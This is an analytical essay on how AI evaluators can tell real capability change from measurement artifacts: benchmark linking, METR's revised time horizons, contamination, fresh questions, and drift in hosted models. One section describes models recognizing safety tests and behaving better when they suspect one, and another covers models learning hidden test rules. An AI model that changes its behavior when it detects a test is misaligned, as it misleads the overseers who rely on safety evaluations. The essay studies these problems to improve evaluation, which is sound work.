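Benchmarks with no questions in common can still have models in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such models to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If two models took both a hard and an easy benchmark, their results show how much harder one is, which lets us compare other models that took only one of them. The method needs plenty of overlap in the benchmarks that different models took, so Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

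Shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the formula does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of this work, instead fixes the values of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so any other model's value can change even if nobody has altered or retested it. Comparisons over time should therefore use values from the same edition of the index.

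Equally hard benchmarks can have different slopes, so the same improvement in a model can produce different gains on each. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, but a model that rises from 140 to 150 on that scale should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML (39% to 59%) and 47 on ARC-AGI (25% to 72%).

To test how much the results depended on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random selection of them and refitted the formula. They had estimated that the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year. Across the repetitions, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchored the scale changed the estimates for individual models only slightly. These checks support the long-run trend more than they support small differences between models. The method also uses each benchmark's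 total score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count about twice as much.

### METR's revised time horizons

The research nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it revised the set of tasks behind these estimates, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228. It also replaced the software that runs the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models in the old set, including these:

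| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 16 to 59 times that of GPT-4 (1106). No single conversion factor could correct the old estimates, because they fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones. The estimated doubling time of the leading models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

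METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those intervals are wide enough to cover a switch to an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets overlap heavily. By METR's counts, 102 tasks were the same in both. An evaluator could estimate every model's horizon from those tasks alone to see how much of the change in the estimates came from the added and corrected tasks.

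METR tested three models on all four combinations of old or new tasks with old or new software. The figures are time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. This fits the results on the new tasks, where switching software made little difference. On the old tasks, however, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon by 35% and o3's by 17%, and METR found that both models completed significantly more of those tasks with the old software. The software's effect seems to depend on the model and the tasks, but the horizons are too imprecise to measure this dependence well.

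Estimates can also change without any model being rerun. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed how METR estimates the time people need for each task. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. Changing the tasks can affect it, as the January revision did. METR's November update changed the tasks again, adding much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

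### Models that nobody can run any more

Old models can be rerun only while they are available. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. METR left some models out of its revision because they were no longer publicly available. It ran two others, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old software before their developer withdrew them.

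Evaluators can rescore saved answers with a new judge or a corrected answer key. For 13 of METR's tasks, the revision changed only the estimate of how long people take to complete them, so the old results would still be usable. But saved answers cannot show how a retired model would have done on new questions.

For retired models, the evaluator can compare scores only on questions that both versions of the benchmark share, or estimate the missing score from other models that took both versions. The second approach needs models of similar ability. METR's benchmark revision lowered the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, so using GPT-5 to convert the score of a retired model from GPT-4's time would probably move it in the wrong direction.

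METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and combined them with the new estimates for later models. The resulting doubling time from 2019 onward was 196 days, the same as before. This agreement depends on the assumption that the revision would not have changed the estimates for the three oldest models. If their estimated horizons had fallen as GPT-4's did, the trend would start lower and the doubling time would be shorter.

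## Fresh questions as a check on what a higher score means

An updated model can score higher on the same questions with the same judge, by more than measurement error would explain, without being any better at what the benchmark is meant to measure. Rerunning the test will not reveal this, because the model will score higher again.

This can happen if the new training material contained the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. It can also happen if the developer trained the model on the same kind of task in the same format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this practice "training on the test task." On safety tests, the new version may simply be better at recognizing a test and may behave differently when it does.

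Contamination and format training resemble practice effects in people. Someone who takes an exam twice may do better the second time because they remember some of the questions or because they know how the exam works. Psychologists can rule out remembered questions by using a parallel form, a second set of questions matched to the first. They can estimate the rest of the practice effect by testing a control group twice.

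The comparison with retesting people has limits. People get their practice from the first test, so the psychologist knows how much each person had. A model gets its practice in training, where one version may see a question and its answer many times and another may never see them. A longer interval between tests helps people forget, but it also gives questions more time to spread online and into the next version's training data. Retesting the old snapshot can't serve as the control group either, because it gets no practice.

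Contamination can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another, trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. The third was trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. An evaluator who saw only a 10-point gain could not tell whether it came from leaked questions or additional training.

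### Comparing the gains on public and fresh questions

To look for leaked questions, an evaluator can give both versions of the model the public benchmark and a newly written set of similar difficulty. Real improvement should raise both scores, while memorized answers should raise only the public one. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Public questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
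| Old version | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| New version | 78% | 69% | 9 points |
| Gain | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |

The difference in differences, 8 − 3 = 5 points, estimates how much of the 8-point gain came from exposure to the public questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a simpler measure, the gap between public and fresh questions for a single model, which is 9 points for the new version. But that gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Subtracting the old version's gap removes that difference if it affects both versions equally, along with any advantage the old version already had from leaked questions.

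The estimate is noisy because it combines four scores. If each set has 500 questions and the update changes 20% of the answers, the standard error is about 2 points for each gain and 2.8 points for the difference between them, so the 5-point difference could be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of 5 points 80% of the time would take about 1,250 questions in each set.

Even with the second subtraction, the main weakness of this design is that the two question sets may differ in difficulty. Suppose the old version scores 70% on the public questions and 60% on the fresh ones, and the update improves both equally, by 1 unit of log-odds. The public score rises 16 points to 86% and the fresh score 20 points to 80%. The difference in differences is then −4 points without any contamination, which would hide a real contamination effect of 4 points. Calculating in log-odds solves this problem,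 but it doesn't help if the two sets require somewhat different skills and the update improved only one of those skills.

It is also hard to check that fresh questions are as difficult as the public ones, because public questions will look easier than they are if a model has seen them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison of 20 models in which some public scores were up to 16 points higher than scores on matched tasks. Both sets had passed formal checks, but differences in difficulty could still plausibly explain part of the gap.

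A better approach is to write all the questions together and hold some back. For *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) wrote 820 reasoning problems, published 615 and kept 205 private. They tested the first models while all 820 were still private, so any gap in scores between the two sets came from difficulty or chance. If a later model shows a wider gap, contamination becomes a likely explanation. The problems took about 11 hours of expert work each, or roughly 9,000 hours in total. Testing a commercial model means sending the private questions to its developer, so Patel and colleagues rely on agreements that the developer won't train on them.

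### From GSM1k to hidden test rules

The best-known experiment with fresh questions is GSM1k. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When asked to pick out the one new problem from a group of five, people succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

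In another check, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 of the new ones. This suggests that the new problems were no harder. But with so few people and a standard deviation of about one problem, the new problems could still have taken about 10% longer to solve.

The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, but this explained only about a third of the variation. Models with large gaps could still solve many new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but solved more than half of them.

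Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either had cleaner training data or could reason well enough not to need memorized answers. They favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

More recently, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks have tests that the model never sees. An LLM judge looked for cases where the model stated a rule that appeared only in those tests.

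| Setting | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 1 of 63 tasks | 9 of 63 tasks |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 6 of 66 tasks | 34 of 66 tasks |

Some of these may be good guesses. In one task, the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test required for four-part harmony, which someone who knows music might guess. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper replicates, found stronger evidence against guessing. When they edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, the newer Kimi model kept following the old rule. Neither result shows how many points the model gained this way.

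*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports scores on 89 programming tasks before and after changes to their requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper treats these drops as a sign of overfitting, but the modified tasks may just be harder. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, and neither model's predecessor was tested on both versions of the tasks, so there are no earlier drops to compare them with.

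Researchers can sometimes observe leaked questions directly in base models, which have not yet been trained further as assistants. In the same paper, the researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test questions and their answers word for word, including 96% of HumanEval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval. Marking every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

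The lower figures may understate a model's ability, since it might have solved some of the reproduced questions anyway. They may also overstate it, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it. An evaluator with access to the base models behind two releases could run this test on both without writing any new questions.

### Questions that became too easy

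An evaluator without fresh questions can check whether some public questions became easier than the overall gain predicts. Psychometricians speak of differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly. It is a failure of measurement invariance on a single question. Stanford AIMS Lab expresses the idea as follows:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + interaction

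The interaction is whatever makes a question unusually easy or hard for one model. A memorized question would have a large positive interaction.

Suppose a group of older models gets a typical question right 60% of the time and a group of newer models 75% of the time, a gain of 0.69 in log-odds. The same gain should raise a question that the older models get right 40% of the time to about 57%. If the newer models get it right 90% of the time, their odds of a correct answer are almost seven times as high as predicted, and the test would flag the question. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard version of this test, compares older and newer models that have similar total scores and combines the results across score levels.

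The test needs many models in each group because a single update can greatly change a model's results on individual questions for ordinary reasons, as Cacioli's two updates showed. One large jump is therefore weak evidence of a leak. A flagged question may also cover a skill that has really improved in newer models. As with the distress questionnaire, the test would miss a shift that affected every question equally.

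Leaks can also distort the total scores that the test uses to match models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a similar problem with translated benchmarks, where the language affects a model's overall performance and makes it unclear what equal ability means. The paper instead compares how questions rank in difficulty across languages. According to the paper, researchers had not yet systematically tested benchmarks for invariance across languages. Tests for invariance across generations of models also appear to be rare.

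*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole benchmarks. It uses 90 models' scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, to predict their scores on the AIME 2025 competition problems. If the AIME problems had leaked into training data, models released after the competition should have done better than predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). The result averages over many developers' models, so it could hide a few contaminated ones. MATH-500 is older than all the models, so its questions could also have leaked and raised the predictions.

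### Practice that carries over to fresh questions

Fresh questions can fail to reveal contamination if the training data contained reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for examples that require the same solution as a test question but use different words. They found such copies for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. Developers usually filter out test questions by looking for matching text, but none of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of these copies.

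The researchers then split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on both.

| Training material | Gain on the copied half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (long reasoning puzzles), exact or reworded | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP, exact | 17 points | 2 points |
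| MBPP, reworded | 9 points | 7 points |

If the copied half were the public benchmark and the other half were the fresh questions, the difference in differences for MuSR would be about zero, even though the whole gain came from training on copies. An evaluator who relied on that result would conclude that the model had become a better reasoner.

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also tested the models on related benchmarks, and most scores did not improve. These controls are imperfect. On TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, Olmo 3 scored only 28%, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. In an earlier version of *Soft Contamination*, training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, the control for MBPP, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a general improvement in programming.

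The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are copies of any given MBPP question. Fine-tuning models on data that included copies of 125 MuSR questions, each at that rate, raised scores on the other MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points compared with clean data. But the copies made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers had also found no natural copies of MuSR questions in the data they searched, so the rate is more realistic for common programming exercises than for unusual puzzles.

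Format training can affect scores on fresh questions in the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.

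To check this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with the originals. The fine-tuned versions scored 9 and 22 points higher, which was similar to the newer models' advantages. Giving both groups the same further training again removed the differences.

Another experiment tested models on the same ARC Challenge and HellaSwag questions in two formats. In the usual format, the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text, and newer models had no clear advantage. When the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models did much better than older ones. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple-choice questions is the more likely explanation.

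The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format. The experiment shows that a fairly small amount of extra training let the older models catch up, but it doesn't show that the newer models' advantage was superficial.

An evaluator who wants to distinguish these causes needs a third test, of the same skill in a different format. In simplified form, the expected results are:

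| Cause of the gain | Public questions | Fresh questions, same format | Same skill, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| Practice on the format | Rise | Rise | Little change |
| Improvement in the skill | Rise | Rise | Rise |

### When format practice is real capability

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as cheating. Developers want models to be good at answering questions, so they train them to do it. *soft contamination* acknowledges a similar objection to its own argument, that developers may reasonably try to cover all common tasks in training instead of hoping that models will generalize to them.

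The objection is right if users will give the model the kind of task that is on the test. A company that wants short Python functions benefits from a model trained to write them, as long as the gain also appears on fresh problems.

Format practice can also make a test more accurate. Some of the older models scored no better than chance on MMLU until the researchers fine-tuned them, and then improved by more than 10 points. Many of them probably knew some of the answers but could not handle the multiple-choice format. For such a model, the score before an update understates its knowledge and the higher score afterwards is more accurate, but the gain does not mean that the model learned more facts.

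The objection fails when someone uses the score to support a broader claim, such as that a gain on logic puzzles shows better general reasoning. It also fails when someone compares training methods or model families that had different amounts of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before testing it, but this requires permission to fine-tune the models. An outside evaluator of a commercial model can usually only add tests in other formats.

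### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a safety test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it recognizes as tests and 20% of the others. If an update raises the share it recognizes from 30% to 70%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 15.5% to 9.5%. The model appears safer, although its behavior in each situation has not changed. Fresh scenarios may not reveal this, because the model could recognize them just as easily.

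Models can differ widely in how often they recognize a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes work by Neo Research, a safety-testing company in Singapore that placed models in fictional scenarios threatening their goals or continued operation. In June 2026, Kimi K2.6 recognized the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1. These models come from different companies, so the figures do not measure how much recognition changes between versions of one model. But if two versions differed by that much, an evaluator could not assume that a lower rate of misbehavior meant the model had improved.

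*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. First, the task itself may be suspicious, for example because the stakes are unusually high. If the model would meet the same tasks in real use, it would be equally suspicious there, so the test would still predict its behavior. Second, the test environment may look artificial, in which case the model may behave differently in real use in ways the test can't predict. To tell the two apart, the institute collected records of models doing real work so that it could compare how often models suspect a test in real and simulated settings.

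An evaluator could make the same comparison before and after an update. Suppose the old version suspects a test in 10% of real tasks and 30% of simulated ones, while the new version suspects a test in 10% of real tasks and 70% of simulated ones. The new version has become better at spotting the simulation, so a lower rate of misbehavior would be weak evidence that it is safer. If suspicion rose equally in both settings, the comparison between versions would be more trustworthy.

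Restricting the comparison to scenarios that neither version recognized as tests only partly solves the problem. The new version may recognize all the obvious tests, which leaves a small and unusual set of scenarios to compare. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the evaluator would then put the scenario in the wrong group.

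## Hosted models tracked over time

To compare an old version of a model with a new one, an evaluator has to know when one replaced the other. Outside evaluators often don't know this when a company runs the model on its own servers. They send prompts to a model by name and get answers, but they can't see the weights, system prompt, safety filters, routing between servers or serving software, and the company can change any of these between two tests.

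### Dated snapshots and moving names

A general name such as gpt-4o points to whichever version the provider currently chooses, and that can change at any time. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 should always point to the same snapshot. An evaluator who plans to repeat a test should therefore use the dated name, but it is only a label, and they have to trust the provider to keep the model behind it fixed. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) contrast this with ordinary software, which engineers can identify by a hash. A hash is a code computed from a file's contents, so anyone can recompute it to check whether the file has changed.

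OpenAI has offered a more detailed identifier, a "system fingerprint" that comes with each response and identifies the configuration that produced it, but now marks the feature as deprecated. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names and counted the fingerprints. The table shows the results for the four GPT-4o names.

| Name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
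|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 19% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 15% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10% | 137 |

Even the dated names had dozens of fingerprints, so an evaluator can't use a fingerprint to confirm that a model is the same as last month. A new fingerprint also doesn't show that the weights or the answers changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and a different type of processor might be enough to alter it. The fingerprints were more useful for finding out which snapshot the general name, gpt-4o, referred to. It shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two.

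### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of a hosted model over time is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions, so the study measures the effect of an announced update and does not show that a dated snapshot changed secretly. The update still mattered to anyone whose product used the general model name instead of a dated version.

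GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in the first version of the paper, and from 84.0% to 51.1% in the revised version. The share of programming problems for which GPT-4's unedited code ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

As a null test, Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers varied without an update. They asked GPT-3.5 roughly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls and ran each snapshot twice. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers and the two June runs on 7.0%, while the March and June snapshots disagreed on 27%. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the difference between versions.

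On a medical licensing exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed and its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

### Behavior or capability

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) argued that people had misread these results. They found evidence of changed behavior (what a model does in response to a particular prompt) but no evidence of lost capability (what it can do).

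Narayanan and Kapoor objected mainly to the prime-number test. All 500 numbers in the first version were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "composite", without checking any of them. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and almost always "composite" in June. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task.

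They also objected that the programming test penalized helpful formatting. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in marks that make a chat window display it neatly. The marks aren't valid Python, so the code failed when the researchers submitted it unedited.

Chen and colleagues addressed both points in the revised paper. They used 1,000 numbers, half prime and half composite, and also tested the code after removing any extra text. They added other tasks, such as counting the "happy" numbers in a range (those that reach 1 if you repeatedly replace the number with the sum of its squared digits).

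| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Prime and composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Happy numbers, asked to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, not asked to reason | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The criticism was right about programming. When formatting was ignored, GPT-4 appeared to have improved, although the gain was only nine problems out of 50. The formatting still caused a real failure for customers whose software ran the code automatically, especially since the prompt had asked for code only. Formatting could also make an update look better than it was. In one program that used GPT-4 to answer questions from Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the March version had often failed to reply in the format the program required.

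The prime-number result is less clear. In June, GPT-4 answered "composite" for almost 99% of the numbers, and its accuracy of 51.1% on a balanced test is about what it would get by always giving that answer. But its March score of 84.0% is well above guessing. If GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right in March, it must have got about 70% of the composites right too. This differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, probably because they left out composite numbers with a factor below 30. The revised test included easier ones, such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3. GPT-4 could therefore do part of the task in March, and its performance did get worse by June, though by much less than the first version of the paper suggested.

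The happy-number results suggest why. The June version did slightly better than the March version when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, but asking for it raised the March version's score by 57 points and the June version's by only 3. On the original prime-number test, which also asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to 4. The June version had apparently stopped working through the steps when asked, which is a change in behavior. In a talk later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their view as "Slightly different prompts needed to elicit capability." An evaluator could test this by looking for a prompt that makes the June version write out its steps and checking whether its accuracy recovers.

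GPT-4's true score on these tests changed, but concluding that the model had lost an ability requires results from several prompts. Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to stay largely the same after release because models acquire them in pretraining, which developers rarely repeat. That assumption is less safe now that developers also use later training stages to teach models to reason.

### Monthly tests in radiology

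Once a month from November 2023 to January 2024, Mitul Gupta and colleagues gave four hosted models the same 172 practice questions for a radiology exam. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, published the results.

| Month | GPT-3.5 | Claude | Google Bard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | 71% | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| December | 58% | 72% | 70% | 77% |
| January | 62% | 73% | 74% | 74% |

The researchers warned of possible "model deterioration", but the evidence for it is weak. Hall (2024) reports in *New Study Examines Short-Term Consistency of Large Language Models in Radiology* that 24% of GPT-4's answers changed between November and December. If all of those changes were between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be √(0.24 ÷ 172), or 3.7 points, so GPT-4's 5-point fall could be chance. GPT-3.5's 13-point fall is harder to attribute to chance,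 because the standard error would be only 5.4 points even if half of its answers had changed.

The larger problem is that the researchers asked each question only once a month, so GPT-4's 24% could come from an update, random variation or both. If they had asked every question twice each month, they could have separated the two. Chen and colleagues could compare their 27% with the disagreement between two runs of one snapshot.

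### Daily and weekly cycles

A model's score could also vary with the time of day. Providers serve more users during working hours, and some might switch to a compressed model to save computing power. To look for such an effect, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They collected 6,930 answers and scored each from 0 to 1. The average was 0.63, with no upward or downward trend.

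In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff used Fourier analysis, which splits a series of scores into regular cycles of different lengths. They found six significant cycles, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, which they calculated explained 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. Together, the cycles could move the average by up to 0.14 from lowest to highest point. They found no peak at 24 hours, but they argue that a daily cycle that differs between weekdays and weekends would produce peaks on either side of 24 hours.

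The paper's own figures imply that random variation between answers would by itself produce almost all of the observed variance, leaving very little to be explained by cycles of this size. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if nothing about the model changed over the three months, an average of ten answers would have a variance of 0.26² ÷ 10, or 0.0068. The six cycles have a combined variance of 0.0014, and if that is 20.3% of the total, the total is 0.0069.

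The analysis tested about 87 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so random noise alone would produce about four apparent cycles. Noise also contributes some variance at every frequency, so the tallest peaks can add up to a substantial total even when there are no cycles.

A small cycle could still exist. A better test using the same data would be to check whether the average scores for each weekday and hour in the first six weeks predict those in the next six. Even if they do, the result would apply only to one question on one provider's servers. Anthropic has stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading tests over at least a full week, which is sensible even if the cycles aren't real, because it also stops a fault that lasts a few hours from affecting the whole test.

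### Eight runs of exactly zero

In June 2026, Liu (2026) reported that the same dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, had changed without notice. The paper, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, examines how an LLM judge's preferences affect a model that learns from its verdicts. A program chose among 11 answering strategies, such as reasoning step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with standard ones, and the program gave more weight to strategies that won and less to those that lost. Liu measured how much the final weights for one type of task depended on whether the program had first trained on another type. A value of 0 means the earlier training made no difference.

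In May, eight runs gave values from 0.74 to 1.74, averaging 1.18. In June, eight runs of the same procedure all gave exactly 0. Liu concluded that a silent update was "the only plausible explanation".

A broken pipeline is more plausible. The program picks strategies at random and adjusts the weights after each verdict, so two training histories should almost never end with identical weights, whatever the judge prefers. The weights became uneven even in Liu's own baseline, where the judge decided at random. Exact zeros would result if the program never adjusted the weights, for example because it received error messages instead of verdicts. Liu had reached GPT-4o through api2d, an intermediary service where requests can also fail.

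Other results in the paper support this explanation. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, all the strategy weights were equal and accuracy was 0. Liu excluded that result as a "data artifact", but it would also occur if no verdicts had arrived. When Liu repeated the main experiment on June 27 through a different service, the effect returned, at 0.99 in one direction and 1.17 in the other. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back within weeks.

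These results don't prove that the snapshot stayed the same in June. The judge's raw replies would probably resolve the question, because they would show whether GPT-4o had returned usable verdicts. An evaluator can also include a few comparisons with an obvious winner in every run. If the judge appears to have no preference even in those comparisons, the evaluator should check the software before attributing the result to the model.

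### Thirty days of Claude Opus 5.5

LiveNerf is a small independent project that tests whether models get worse after release. Its creator, who writes as NinjaHawk (2026), published the first results in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. The project began testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about two and a half days after the model launched.

NinjaHawk first asked the model 2,336 questions from science, mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, four times each. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. Small changes are hard to detect with such questions, so LiveNerf kept 78 that the model sometimes missed and ran them daily with 12 control questions. The prompts, grading and Claude Code version stayed fixed.

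| Period | Accuracy | Change from first ten days | Median answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 |

Neither change is larger than its standard error. The 90% interval for the last period runs from about −4.5 to +1.5 points, which gives an equivalence bound of 4.5 points. NinjaHawk reports a minimum detectable change of 6.6 points, more than the usual 2.8 standard errors (5.0 points), mainly because the project set a stricter 99% threshold in advance.

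A 4.5-point fall on these 78 questions might be a very small change overall. They are only 3% of those screened, so if the model answered the rest as before, its accuracy on the full set would fall by about 0.15 points. Choosing uncertain questions makes the test more sensitive to slight changes in ability. Regression toward the mean should not distort the comparison, because the baseline came from new answers rather than the ones used to choose the questions.

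However, selecting questions that a model answers inconsistently also selects for faulty questions, because the faults may cause the inconsistency. Of the 80 questions NinjaHawk reviewed, two of which the project later excluded, 8 seemed to have the wrong answer in the key and about 30 were ambiguous. An improved model would lose points on a question with a wrong answer key.

NinjaHawk also made known changes, much as Kaplan did with fine-tuning, to see whether the test would detect them.

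| Known change | Accuracy | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low instead of high reasoning effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | about −23% |

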